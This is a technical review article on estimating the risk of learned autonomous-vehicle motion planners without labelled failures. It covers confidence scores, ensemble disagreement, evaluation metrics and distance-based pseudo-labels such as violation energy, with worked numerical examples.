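# Estimating the risk of an autonomous planner's decisions without labelled failures

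## What does a planner produce, and why are its failures so rarely labelled?

A motion planner is the software that decides where an automated vehicle will go over the next few seconds. Traditional planners search for the path that scores best under a formula that engineers wrote by hand. Learned planners replace most of that formula with a neural network, which developers train on recordings of human driving until its output resembles what a human did in a similar scene. Learned planners handle most ordinary traffic but sometimes steer into another vehicle or off the road. A warning at the moment of decision would let the vehicle brake or hand control to a person, and engineers could collect the difficult scene for later training.

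Such a warning usually comes from a monitor, a separate module that takes what the planner computes as input and returns a risk score, a number that rises with the estimated danger. The planner is normally frozen, meaning that its weights do not change while the monitor trains. If there were a long record of the planner's own crashes, training the monitor would be a routine classification problem. Almost no such record exists, and much of the research on these monitors is about what to use instead.

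### From scene to steering

*REDOUBT* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the design shared by the four learned planners it monitors. The planner receives the states of the ego vehicle (the vehicle under assessment) and the moving road users around it, along with the static objects and a map. A scene encoder compresses these inputs into a list of numbers, which a decoder uses to produce forecasts for the other road users and several candidate trajectories for the ego vehicle. Each candidate has a trajectory probability. To compute it, the network usually gives each candidate a raw score, or logit, and a softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The planner then picks the most probable candidate that respects its traffic constraints.

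Other planners start from camera or lidar data and differ in how many candidate trajectories they propose. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one planner that proposes eight and another that proposes twenty. The planner in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) proposes 64, each a sequence of eight poses half a second apart. Both studies select the final trajectory by a learned score instead of its probability.

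Only one candidate reaches the road, because the controller needs a single trajectory to follow. The planned poses need not be ones that a car could drive exactly. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, describe how nuPlan, a widely used benchmark built from real drives, deals with this. A tracking controller works out the control inputs that keep the vehicle close to the plan, and a simple model of vehicle motion then moves it forward. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, write one step of this loop as

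s(t+1) = C(π(m, x)),

where m is the map, x the recent motion of everyone in the scene, π the planner, C the controller and s(t+1) the ego vehicle's next state. The loop runs ten times a second.

Whether a failure occurs therefore depends on the path the vehicle drives, which can differ from the one the planner produced. When Li and colleagues built trajectories that deliberately crossed the road edge, the tracking controller removed excursions of about 7 cm.

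### Forecasts, plans and the tests for each

The planner forecasts what others will do and plans what the ego vehicle should do. Much of the earlier work on uncertainty in driving dealt with forecasts, and its results do not automatically apply to plans. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, give a simple example. The planner expects a neighbouring car to stay in its lane. That forecast is equally wrong whether the car turns into the ego vehicle's lane or away from it, but only the first mistake is dangerous.

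Plans are also harder to check against a recording than forecasts are. The recording shows where the other car went, so anyone can compare a forecast with it, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the car had followed a different plan from the human driver's.

An open-loop test ignores this difficulty. It compares the plan with the recording, typically through the average distance between planned and recorded positions, and never executes the plan. In a closed-loop test the simulated vehicle drives the plan, and the planner must then deal with the situation it has created. The other road users can behave in two ways:

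- **Non-reactive:** they replay the recording whatever the ego vehicle does. As the first paper on the benchmark, *NuPlan* (2021), points out, replayed vehicles can then naively run into the ego vehicle, for instance when it brakes earlier than the human did.
- **Reactive:** they respond. In the standard nuPlan set-up, vehicles adjust their speed to whatever is ahead of them, using a car-following rule called the Intelligent Driver Model. Pedestrians and cyclists still replay the log, because their behaviour is hard to model.

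NAVSIM, the benchmark that Li and colleagues used, falls in between. It runs a single four-second plan against recorded traffic, and the planner cannot revise the plan along the way.

Which planner scores higher can depend on the test. In the nuPlan experiments of Karnchanachari and colleagues, a learned planner called UrbanDriver scored 0.90 in open loop, and 0.68 and 0.67 in the non-reactive and reactive closed-loop tests. A simple rule-based planner scored 0.30 in open loop but 0.73 and 0.76 in closed loop. The rule-based planner had some advantage in the reactive test, where the traffic follows a similar rule, but it also scored higher in the non-reactive test, where it had no such advantage.

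More recent planners show a similar gap between open-loop and closed-loop performance. Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (*CriticalScenes*, 2026) trained two planners further on synthetic emergencies. SparseDrive's closed-loop collision rate fell from 52.7% to 28.2%, while UniAD improved substantially in open loop but only modestly in closed loop. A monitor that predicts open-loop error well may therefore not predict crashes.

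One weakness of closed-loop results is that the number of failures depends partly on the simulated traffic. Peng and colleagues ran the same planner for eight seconds at a time in three kinds of traffic. The ego vehicle's collision rate was 1.53% with replayed vehicles, 2.33% with rule-based vehicles and 1.45% with vehicles controlled by a learned model.

### What counts as a failure

Most of the monitors predict one or both of two violations, which nuPlan defines. An **at-fault collision** is one for which the ego vehicle could be responsible: it hits something stationary, a road user in front of it, or, while changing lanes, a road user in an adjacent lane. The collision does not count if another vehicle hits the ego vehicle from behind or if the ego vehicle is standing still. An **off-road event** occurs when the ego vehicle leaves the mapped drivable area. The benchmark checks the corners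 of the vehicle's bounding box, so one corner over the edge can be enough.

Some studies use other rules. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) count a plan as colliding when it brings the ego vehicle within one metre of another road user's recorded position. This includes near misses that nuPlan would not count, so failure rates from different studies are not directly comparable.

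### Why the labels are missing

One reason failures are rarely labelled is that the people who record driving data drive well. The nuPlan recordings cover 1,282 hours in four cities, and the operators had instructions to drive naturally and safely. Theocharous and colleagues note that imminent collisions and emergency manoeuvres are rare in such data. Hand-labelling does not help much. Farid and colleagues inspected 2,568 short stretches of simulated driving for forecasting errors that endangered the ego vehicle and found them in only 3.5%, even though the other vehicles could react.

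More data of the same kind would not solve the problem either, because a log contains only one trajectory per scene, the human's, and what followed from it. If a planner proposes 64 trajectories, nobody observed what would have followed from those that differ from the human's, including the one the planner prefers.

A simulator can supply the missing outcomes, but this takes a lot of computation. Rao and colleagues searched for good and bad alternatives to the human trajectory in each training scene, with an initial limit of 3,072 simulated executions per scene and up to 32,768 where the search proved difficult. They trained on about 103,000 recorded scenes, so the initial limit alone allows for more than 300 million executions. The labels also go out of date whenever training changes the planner's candidates. The new candidates then have to be simulated, and Rao and colleagues score refined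 candidates afresh during training.

It would be a mistake to conclude that the failures themselves are rare. Li and colleagues simulated every proposal of their two planners on the training scenes:

| Planner | Proposals that fail on collision | Proposals that fail on drivable area |
|---|---|---|
| MeanFuser | 8.4% | 8.9% |
| DiffusionDrive | 16.6% | 15.8% |

Selection removes most of the bad candidates. On the test scenes, the trajectories that DiffusionDrive chose scored 98.2 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions and 96.2 for staying in the drivable area. In the failures that remain, the planner ranked a bad trajectory above all its alternatives. A monitor of the final decision has to find these failures, which is probably harder than telling good candidates from bad ones.

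### Four degrees of missing supervision

Methods that work "without labelled failures" differ in how much information about failure their training uses, so it helps to sort them by the source of the training signal.

| Training signal | Example |
|---|---|
| Normal driving only | Wang and colleagues model how common each kind of scene is in the training data and treat uncommon scenes as suspect. |
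| Pseudo-labels from geometry | The same monitor learns to flag trajectories whose violation energy, a penalty for coming close to obstacles or road edges, exceeds a threshold. |
| The planner's own training loss | Xiong and colleagues train a small network to predict whether a frozen planner's collision loss is positive. |
| Outcomes from simulation | Li and colleagues execute each candidate in a simulator and train a scorer on the results. |

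A monitor trained only on normal driving has no examples of failure to learn from. Wang and colleagues use flow matching, which trains a network to transform a simple random distribution into the distribution of the encoded scenes. Running the transformation backwards gives the likelihood of a new scene. A low likelihood indicates that the scene is unfamiliar, but treating unfamiliar scenes as dangerous is an assumption.

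In the other three cases, the monitor has a training target for failure. A pseudo-label is a target that a rule computes in place of an observed failure. A collision loss is similar because it also measures overlap or distance, but developers already compute it when they train the planner, using the recorded movements of other road users. Simulation gives the most complete target because it includes the controller and shows what happened on the driven path.

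"Without labelled failures" usually means without *observed* failures. Researchers write a rule that defines a crash and apply it to plans or simulated drives, rather than recording crashes of real cars. The phrase also refers only to training. Researchers still need failures to test whether a monitor works, and in closed-loop studies these come from a simulator.

### Ambiguity, ignorance and risk

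The word "uncertainty" covers several things here, and a monitor that measures one of them may be useless for another.

**Ambiguity** means that more than one manoeuvre is acceptable. Behind a slow cyclist, one careful driver overtakes and another waits. A planner that has learned from both may give each option a probability of 0.5, and both may be safe. More data does not remove uncertainty that comes from the randomness of human behaviour, for which Farid and colleagues use the standard term *aleatoric*.

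**Ignorance**, or *epistemic* uncertainty in standard terms, means that the planner has not learned enough about the situation. In principle, more data reduces it. Wang and colleagues left passenger drop-off areas out of a planner's training data and show an example where its planned trajectory through one drifts off the drivable area.

For a monitor, **risk** is the probability of a violation given the scene and the trajectory the vehicle is about to drive. The probability a planner assigns to a trajectory is closer to an estimate of how likely a human would be to drive that way, because the planner learned by imitation. Xiong and colleagues similarly argue that the candidate probabilities in end-to-end planners quantify a trajectory's ambiguity, not its collision risk.

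Risk, unfamiliarity and uncertainty often occur together, but not always. Wang and colleagues describe a left turn through dense traffic in which the planner's chosen trajectory and the alternatives all led to a collision, even though its training had included similar scenes. Conversely, unfamiliar scenes often pass without incident. A planner can also be fully confident in a path that runs through a bus it has not detected. Xiong and colleagues found that between 10.6% and 20.7% of the collisions in their open-loop data, depending on the planner, involved an object the planner had not detected.

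### How to tell whether a risk score is any good

Suppose a monitor has scored ten decisions, of which two, A and E, ended in a violation:

| Decision | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Outcome | fails | safe | safe | safe | fails | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |

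**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random failure gets a higher score than a random safe case. Two failures and eight safe cases make 16 pairs. Failure A outranks all eight safe cases and failure E outranks five, so the AUROC is 13/16, or about 0.81. Random scores would give 0.5.

**Average precision (AP)** measures how reliably alarms correspond to failures. We rank the decisions from highest score to lowest and, at each failure, calculate the share of decisions up to and including that one that were failures. This share is 1 out of 1 at A and 2 out of 5 at E, so AP is the average of 1 and 0.4, which is 0.70.

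**FPR95** is the false-positive rate at a threshold that catches 95% of the positive cases, and lower is better. If failures are the positive class, the threshold has to drop to 0.50 to catch both. It then also flags B, C and D, three of the eight safe cases, so the FPR95 is 37.5%.

FPR95 depends on which class is treated as positive, and studies differ on this. If safe decisions were the positive class in the example, the monitor would have to accept all eight, up to B at 0.80. It would then also accept E, one of the two failures, so the FPR95 would be 50%. Wang and colleagues use both conventions in the same paper. When they detect unfamiliar scenes, they treat familiar scenes as positive, so FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar scenes mistaken for familiar ones. When they detect violations, they treat violations as positive, so it is the share of compliant decisions that set off a false alarm.

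AP can mislead in a different way because it depends on the base rate, the share of decisions that end in failure. If the table held ten copies of each safe decision, failures would fall from 20% of the total to about 2.4%. AUROC and FPR95 would not change, but 30 safe decisions would now outrank E, so the precision at E would fall to 2 out of 32 and AP would drop from 0.70 to about 0.53.

The effect is large in practice. One monitor by Xiong and colleagues reached an AUROC of 90.3% and an AP of 61.8% on ordinary recorded driving, where 8.1% of samples were positive. In simulated emergencies, where 50.4% were positive, its AUROC fell slightly to 87.2%, but its AP rose to 88.5%. Anyone comparing only the AP figures might think the monitor worked better in emergencies.

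All three measures depend only on the order of the scores. Squaring every score in the table would change 0.90 to 0.81 and 0.50 to 0.25 but leave the measures unchanged. Calibration, meaning whether decisions with a score of 0.9 fail nine times out of ten, needs a separate test.

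## What do the probabilities of candidate trajectories say about risk?

The easiest risk score to obtain uses the probabilities or logits that a planner already computes when it ranks candidate trajectories, so it needs no separate training. The score reduces these values to a single measure of confidence for each decision, on the assumption that confidence is lower when the planner is about to fail. In tests, this works somewhat better than chance. Much of the weakness comes from the way planners learn their probabilities.

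### Five scores from one set of candidates

Suppose a planner proposes N candidates. Candidate i has the logit zᵢ and ends at position yᵢ. The softmax gives it the probability pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Five scores follow from these quantities:

| Score | Formula | Value when the planner is unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | max pᵢ | low |
| Highest logit | max zᵢ | low |
| Entropy | −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ | high |
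| Energy score | E = ln Σ exp(zᵢ) | low |
| Spread | Σ pᵢ‖yᵢ − ȳ‖², with ȳ = Σ pᵢyᵢ | high |

The use of the highest probability as a measure of risk comes from image classification, where networks tend to give their wrong answers less probability than their right ones. Entropy also depends on the other candidates' probabilities. If a planner gives two candidates a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy is 0.69. If it gives one candidate 0.5 and five others 0.1 each, the highest probability is still 0.5, but the entropy is 1.50.

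Both scores ignore the overall level of the logits. The logits (5, 3) and (2, 0) produce identical probabilities, although the first pair is higher throughout. Networks often produce larger raw scores for inputs that resemble their training data, so the level may carry information that the softmax removes. The highest logit and the energy score keep it. The two are closely related, since rearranging the softmax formula gives

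E = max zᵢ − ln(max pᵢ).

With N candidate trajectories, the highest probability is at least 1/N, so the energy exceeds the highest logit by at most ln N, which is 1.79 for six candidates. If logits vary between scenes by much more than that, the two scores rank the scenes in nearly the same order.

A weakness of the first four scores is that they ignore how similar the candidates are to each other. If a planner replaces one candidate that has probability 0.9 with two almost identical ones at 0.45 each, the highest probability halves and the entropy rises, even though the vehicle would drive almost the same path. This matters most for planners that choose from a large fixed set of trajectories. VADv2, for example, assigns a probability to each of 4,096 trajectories, according to *Using Diffusion Ensembles to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025).

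Spread avoids the problem because it measures distances. It also works without probabilities if the planner can produce many samples. A diffusion model, for instance, turns random noise into a trajectory, so different noise can give different trajectories. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Wintel, Høeg and colleagues, 2026) uses such a model as the planner.

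### Two safe routes and one dangerous one

Consider the slow cyclist and the undetected bus from the previous section, with two candidates in each scene. Behind the cyclist, the two safe options, at 0.5 each, end 20 m apart. In the other scene, the planner gives 0.95 to a path that runs through the bus and 0.05 to another path that ends 5 m away. With logits of (2, 2) for the cyclist and (2.94, 0) for the bus, the scores are:

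| | Cyclist, both routes safe | Bus, chosen route collides |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Highest logit | 2.00 | 2.94 |
| Entropy | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Energy score | 2.69 | 3.00 |
| Spread | 100 m² | 1.2 m² |

All five scores rank the cyclist scene as riskier. A monitor with a threshold between the values in the two columns would raise an alarm behind the cyclist but not before the collision.

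The scores measure how evenly the planner spreads probability across its options. In *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024) argue that whether such uncertainty matters depends on how the rest of the system uses the measurement. One of their measures is the entropy over the possible manoeuvres of the nearest other vehicle. As this entropy rises, one of the planners they built keeps further away from that vehicle, while another relies less on the forecast and stays closer to the centre of its lane. The same entropy therefore leads to different driving, and its value alone does not determine which response is safer.

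Ambiguity can still contribute to a crash. A planner that replans ten times a second might alternate between overtaking and waiting until neither is safe. But the danger comes from switching, and high entropy in one frame does not show that the planner will switch.

### What imitation teaches the probabilities

PlanTF, one of the four planners that Wang and colleagues monitor, learns purely by imitation. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving*, use the recorded human trajectory as the correct answer in training. When a planner of this type has several candidates, a common recipe is to find the candidate k closest to the human trajectory and treat it as the right class in a classification problem. The loss is then −ln pₖ, and its derivative with respect to each logit is

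- pₖ − 1 for the candidate closest to the human trajectory,
- pᵢ for every other candidate.

Training moves each logit in the opposite direction to its derivative. Suppose two of the other candidates each have a probability of 0.3. One brakes slightly earlier than the human did, and the other drives into oncoming traffic. Training pushes both logits down equally, because the formula doesn't depend on what would have happened on either path. The planner can learn to avoid collisions this way, but only because the human drivers avoided them. It receives no signal that the first candidate is merely unusual and the second is dangerous.

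Some planners add a safety term to this recipe. PlanScope, for example, trains with a loss based on distances to obstacles, and many end-to-end planners penalise plans that come too close to other road users. Such terms can make the trajectories safer, but the probabilities do not estimate collision risk unless the loss also trains them to predict collisions.

Better imitation does not guarantee better driving either. Cheng and colleagues tested their planner with the vehicle's past motion as an input and with only its current position and heading. The past motion raised the open-loop score from 81 to 90 out of 100 but lowered the non-reactive closed-loop score from 86 to 61. They suspect that the planner learned to continue its earlier motion without learning why the human moved that way. Such a planner could assign a high probability to driving straight on when it should brake.

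Even a perfect copy of the human trajectory can perform worse once a controller has to follow it. Cheng and colleagues replayed the recorded trajectories in a set of difficult scenes. The non-reactive score was 91.6 when the vehicle followed them exactly and 86.0 when it used nuPlan's standard controller. The score also covers comfort and progress, so the difference does not measure crashes alone. Imitation training leaves out the controller, so the probabilities do not account for this drop in score.

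### What goes into the energy score

Adding a constant c to every logit raises the energy score by c but leaves the probabilities unchanged. If both logits in the cyclist scene were 5 instead of 2, the planner would still divide its probability equally and make the same choice, but the energy would be 5.69 instead of 2.69. The cyclist scene would then look safer than the bus scene.

The imitation loss does not fix the overall level of the candidates' logits. Its derivatives with respect to the logits sum to zero, so it changes the logits relative to one another but never directly raises or lowers them all together. Any relationship between the level and the scene is a by-product of how the network processes its input. The level may help to recognise unfamiliar scenes, but the same value is not guaranteed to mean the same thing in two planners, or in one planner before and after retraining.

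It therefore matters whether the formula receives logits or probabilities. Wang and colleagues write their score as the log of Σ exp(pᵢ), using the symbol that they earlier define as a candidate's probability. Read literally, the formula leaves very little room for the score to vary. With six candidates:

- **Uniform probabilities:** each is 1/6, and the score is ln(6 × e^(1/6)) = 1.96.
- **Complete certainty:** one is 1 and the others are 0, and the score is ln(e + 5) = 2.04.

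With 4,096 candidate trajectories, the whole range would shrink to less than 0.0002. Wang and colleagues normalise the score before combining it with others, and such rescaling could widen the range. But it could not recover the level of the logits, so the score would still measure only how concentrated the probabilities are.

Results from Wang and colleagues suggest that they computed the energy score from logits when they tested it on its own. They compared four scores on recognising unfamiliar scenes, defined as the rarer half of nuPlan's scenario types. For PlanTF in open loop, the AUROC was 75.9% for energy and 75.1% for the highest logit, but only 64.3% for the highest probability and 58.8% for entropy. A score computed from probabilities alone would probably perform more like the last two. Their code is public, and anyone reusing the score should check there which input it takes.

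Averaged over the four planners, the AUROC for recognising unfamiliar scenes was:

| Score | Open loop | Non-reactive | Reactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 68.0% | 65.9% | 61.2% |
| Highest logit | 68.7% | 68.8% | 66.7% |
| Entropy | 59.8% | 58.9% | 58.2% |
| Energy score | 70.5% | 68.5% | 65.3% |

The two scores that depend on the absolute level of the logits did best in all three settings, though they beat the highest probability only slightly in open loop. Entropy did worst, perhaps because it is also high at familiar junctions with several reasonable routes.

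### Energy alone as a warning of violations

Recognising an unfamiliar scene is a different task from predicting a violation. For violations, Wang and colleagues tested only the energy score among these four. The averages over the four planners were:

| Simulated traffic | Violation | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-reactive | At-fault collision | 59.9% | 83.5% |
| Non-reactive | Off-road event | 59.9% | 79.6% |
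| Reactive | At-fault collision | 65.7% | 83.4% |
| Reactive | Off-road event | 67.1% | 74.4% |

An AUROC of 59.9% is not far above the 50% expected from random scores, and the FPR95 is more discouraging. To catch 95% of the collisions in non-reactive traffic, a monitor would have to flag more than four fifths of the decisions that caused no collision, and a vehicle could not brake that often.

The results behind the averages also vary widely by planner and type of failure. In reactive traffic, the score reached 71.6% for PLUTO's collisions but only 55.7% for its off-road events. With PlanScope, it was higher for off-road events (73.7%) than for collisions (67.2%). Energy gives one number per decision and cannot distinguish the two kinds of failure, so whether it works for either depends on the planner.

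Some of the energy score's limited success may come from recognising rare scenes. The test set contained up to 500 scenarios of each type, which gives rare types far more weight than they have in ordinary driving. If planners fail more often in rare scenes, a score that detects unfamiliarity will also detect some failures. In non-reactive traffic, energy was better at recognising unfamiliar scenes (68.5%) than at predicting collisions (59.9%), which fits this explanation but does not prove it. The score could do worse on ordinary routes, where nearly every scene is familiar. It is more useful as a supplement, since adding it to a trained violation predictor improves the average results.

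### Disagreement between passes and planners

A single planner can assign a high probability to a bad trajectory, so researchers also compare several plans for the same scene. One method, Monte Carlo dropout, uses a training technique that switches off a random share of the network's units. Leaving it on after training makes each pass through the network produce a slightly different plan. The other method is to train an ensemble of planners from different random starting points. The planners should learn similar behaviour where training data are plentiful, and they have more freedom to differ where data are thin. Disagreement between plans is therefore meant to detect scenes that the training data cover poorly, while the spread within one planner's candidates mostly reflects ambiguity in the scene.

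Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Failure Detection for Motion Prediction of Autonomous Driving*, separate the two with a standard calculation. *Total entropy* is the entropy of the members' averaged probabilities. *Data entropy* is the average of the members' individual entropies. The difference between them, called *mutual information*, measures disagreement. Three cases with two planners show how this works:

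| Planner 1 | Planner 2 | Total entropy | Data entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| overtake 0.5, wait 0.5 | overtake 0.5, wait 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| overtake 1, wait 0 | overtake 0, wait 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| overtake 1, wait 0 | overtake 1, wait 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both planners' predictions in the first pair indicate an ambiguous scene, but those in the second pair conflict, so at least one planner in that pair has probably learned something wrong or too little. Total entropy alone cannot distinguish these two cases. In the third case all three measures are zero, and they would still be zero if a car were approaching in the overtaking lane and both planners had missed it.

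Shao and colleagues tested such scores on forecasts of other road users at intersections. Using five networks, they identified wrongly predicted manoeuvres with an AUROC of 0.918 from the highest averaged probability, 0.911 from total entropy and 0.864 from mutual information. The AUROC for the highest averaged probability was still 0.912 at a Bulgarian intersection that was not in the training data, but fell to 0.793 at a new one in the United States. Average mutual information was higher at both new sites than at the original one, as expected if it measures ignorance, but total entropy was slightly lower at the Bulgarian site.

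These figures are far better than those for planners, probably because failure is defined differently. A forecast fails if the other vehicle turns left when the network predicted straight on, and the network's probabilities are trained to predict exactly that choice of manoeuvre. But a plan does not fail merely because the human would have chosen another manoeuvre. Even for forecasts, the manoeuvre scores were less useful when failure meant a large error in position. On a scale where 0 is random ordering and 1 is perfect, they reached about 0.46 to 0.48 for average position errors, against 0.73 to 0.81 for the spread of the members' predicted positions.

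Shao and colleagues also tested spread on PGP, a forecasting method that samples many trajectories and groups them into clusters before output. A single PGP model scored only 0.24 to 0.30 on the same scale. They suggest that the sampling and clustering distort the spread. If so, spread partly depends on how a method generates its candidates.

*Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos and colleagues, 2020) had already used disagreement among predicted trajectories to detect unfamiliar driving conditions. The *Shifts* dataset (Malinin, Band and colleagues, 2021) later supplied standard baselines for this kind of test. Wang and colleagues ran two of these baselines, model averaging and a variance score based on the work of Filos and colleagues, on their four nuPlan planners.

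That test concerned imitation error, the difference between the planner's trajectory and the human's recorded one. It replaces the planner's trajectories with the recorded ones, starting with those the score rates as least certain, and tracks how quickly the average error falls. A smaller area under the curve is better. For PLUTO, the area was 0.370 with model averaging and 0.350 with variance, while a perfect ordering would give 0.277. A network trained to predict the error scored 0.297, and it also beat both baselines on the other three planners. The baselines were therefore worse than the trained network even at finding plans that differ from the human's, and Wang and colleagues did not test them on closed-loop violations.

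Xiong and colleagues tested disagreement between plans against predicted collisions, using recorded drives from the nuScenes dataset. For Monte Carlo dropout, they ran the planning head of the end-to-end planner UniAD four extra times with a dropout rate of 0.1. For the ensembles, they trained five versions of UniAD's later modules and five of the planning modules of VAD, another end-to-end planner. Each score was the variance of the plans' endpoints.

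| Planner and method | AUROC (95% interval) | AP | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, dropout | 64.0% (58.9–68.7) | 11.6% | 8.1% |
| UniAD, ensemble | 59.9% (56.1–63.8) | 10.7% | 8.1% |
| VAD, ensemble | 62.7% (56.4–68.8) | 12.7% | 7.7% |

The intervals exclude 50%, so the scores carry some information about collisions. But their APs are only a few points above the base rate, which is close to the AP of a random score. Using ten dropout passes instead of four helped little, raising the AUROC to 66.7% and the AP to 12.1%.

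The design of these ensembles may have limited their performance. The members of each ensemble shared frozen perception modules, and the VAD members also shared their forecasts of other vehicles. If the shared modules failed to detect a pedestrian, all five members would probably plan without accounting for the pedestrian, and their plans might closely agree. Disagreement among fully separate planners might be more useful, but training them would take much more compute.

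The choice of score probably matters more. Endpoint variance does not take into account where the obstacles are. It is high when five planners stop at different points on an empty road, where there is no collision risk, and near zero when all five drive into the car ahead. The same UniAD ensemble did much better when Xiong and colleagues counted the members whose plans came too close to road users in their own predictions.

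## How can distances to obstacles and road edges replace violation labels?

Every driving log records obstacles and road edges, which endpoint variance doesn't account for. Their positions can provide a training target even where nobody crashed. For example, a simple rule can label a planned path as a collision if it runs through a parked van, even if nobody drove that path.

Wang and colleagues train their monitor, REDOUBT, on labels of this kind. It predicts violations in simulation clearly better than the energy score, but its labels differ in several ways from the violations they represent.

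### A penalty first used to train planners

The rule comes from a safety term that some planners add to imitation training. *PLUTO* (Cheng, Chen and Chen, 2024) describes an efficient version, used to train the planner of the same name. Earlier planners had similar penalties, but these either required the planner to output a heatmap or drew every trajectory point as a separate image. Drawing the images took so much memory that developers could only use short plans with few time steps.

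PLUTO's version draws the forbidden areas once and then looks up distances:

1. Draw the scene from above on a grid and mark every forbidden cell. PLUTO's grid has 500 by 500 cells of 20 cm each, so it covers a square of 100 m by 100 m.
2. Give each cell its distance to the nearest edge of a forbidden area. This produces a signed distance map, with positive values on the road, zero at the edge and negative values beyond it.
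3. Cover the vehicle with circles of radius R and place them at each planned pose. PLUTO uses three circles.
4. Look up the distance d at the centre of each circle, interpolating between the four nearest cells.
5. Apply the penalty max(0, R + m − d), where m is a safety margin.

The loss sums the circles' penalties and averages the total over time. Cheng and colleagues explain the method for road edges and note that a slight change to the map makes it work for collisions.

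A training loss also has to indicate which way to shift the trajectory. *2025 08 13 collission loss* (2025), a technical blog post about PLUTO's penalty, points out that this direction comes from the gradient of the distance map, not from the size of the loss. Interpolation makes the gradient available. A threshold would be useless for steering a trajectory, but a label needs only the map's value, so a monitor can apply a threshold to the same map.

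The penalty seems to have helped PLUTO a little. Adding it raised the collision score from 97.4 to 98.0 out of 100 and the drivable-area score from 97.6 to 98.4, but the time-to-collision score fell from 95.1 to 93.5. With at most 280 test scenarios, each gain amounts to about two scenarios. Cheng and colleagues consider the difference in actual driving larger than the scores suggest, but the planner still fails sometimes.

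*iPlanner* (2023), a planner for mobile robots, had already combined a distance map with a predicted collision probability for each trajectory. It trains its planner and collision predictor together, whereas REDOUBT leaves the planner unchanged.

### Calculating the violation energy

Wang and colleagues drop PLUTO's safety margin and use a different penalty for each type of violation:

- **Collision:** max(0, exp(R − d) − 1)
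- **Off-road event:** max(0, R − d)

Both are zero unless a circle overlaps the obstacle or road edge. The violation energy of a trajectory with T time steps is

E = (1/T) Σₜ Σᵢ φ(dᵢₜ),

where φ is one of the two penalties and dᵢₜ is the distance for circle i at time t. The published formula also multiplies each penalty by a mask, which is 1 if the circle intersects the region of interest and 0 otherwise. As described, the mask changes nothing, because the penalty is already zero for a circle that does not overlap.

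Suppose one circle with a radius of 1 m represents the vehicle, and the plan has four time steps. To compare the penalties, we use the same distances for an obstacle and a road edge:

| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1.5 m | 1.0 m | 0.6 m | 0.2 m | |
| Collision penalty | 0 | 0 | 0.49 | 1.23 | 0.43 |
| Off-road penalty | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

With a threshold of 0.35, the trajectory gets a positive label for collision and a negative one for leaving the road.

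Wang and colleagues chose the exponential penalty to make the collision energy more sensitive near obstacles, and the linear penalty for road edges to avoid punishing minor deviations too heavily. The two penalties are almost the same for small overlaps. At 10 cm, the collision penalty is 0.105 and the road-edge penalty is 0.100, but at 1 m they are 1.72 and 1.00.

The energy varies only among trajectories that overlap something, although the paper presents it as a dense, continuous measure of risk, in contrast to sparse yes-or-no labels. A path that leaves 5 cm between the circle and a cyclist has an energy of zero, and so does one that leaves 5 m. PLUTO's safety margin would distinguish them. With a margin of 0.5 m, even the second time step in the example, where the circle only touches the obstacle, would have a penalty of 0.5.

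### What the threshold removes

REDOUBT compares the energy with a threshold and uses the result, rather than the energy itself, as the network's training target. Wang and colleagues call this target a "soft binary indicator", but their formula allows only 0 and 1. With a threshold of 0.35, energies of 0.36 and 3.0 would therefore get the same label, while 0.34 would get the opposite one.

With a threshold of zero, the choice between the exponential and linear penalties would not matter, because both would label every trajectory with any overlap. With a higher threshold, the choice matters mainly because it changes how overlaps add up. Eight time steps with a 10 cm overlap each and a single time step with an 80 cm overlap both have a linear total of 0.80. Their exponential totals are 0.84 and 1.23, so the exponential penalty gives more weight to one deep overlap than to many shallow ones.

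The paper does not give the threshold's value, and the right value depends on the plan's length. PLUTO plans 80 time steps over eight seconds. If the two overlaps in the example were the only ones in such a plan, the collision energy would fall from 0.43 to 0.02. The averaging can also make a fast crash look milder than a slow one, because a planned path can pass straight through an obstacle, and at 15 m/s it overlaps the obstacle for only a fifteenth as long as at 1 m/s.

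PLUTO's published pseudo-code handles short overlaps differently. It divides the total penalty by the number of circles that incur a penalty, whereas the formula in the same paper divides by the number of time steps. For the collision penalties in the example, the pseudo-code gives 0.86 however long the plan is.

The circles introduce another error. Three equal circles can cover a car 5 m long and 2 m wide only if their radius is at least 1.30 m, so they stick out 30 cm on each side. Consider two eight-second plans for such a car:

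| Plan | Overlap of the circles with the road edge | Off-road energy |
|---|---|---|
| Drives parallel to the edge, 20 cm inside it | three circles by 10 cm, at all 80 time steps | 0.31 |
| Crosses the edge by 50 cm for half a second | one circle by 80 cm, at 5 time steps | 0.05 |

Any threshold between 0.05 and 0.31 would label the harmless plan as a violation and miss the real one. Smaller circles would reduce the false labels but would not cover the car's corners, which nuPlan checks. Wang and colleagues do not report their radius, so these figures only illustrate the problem.

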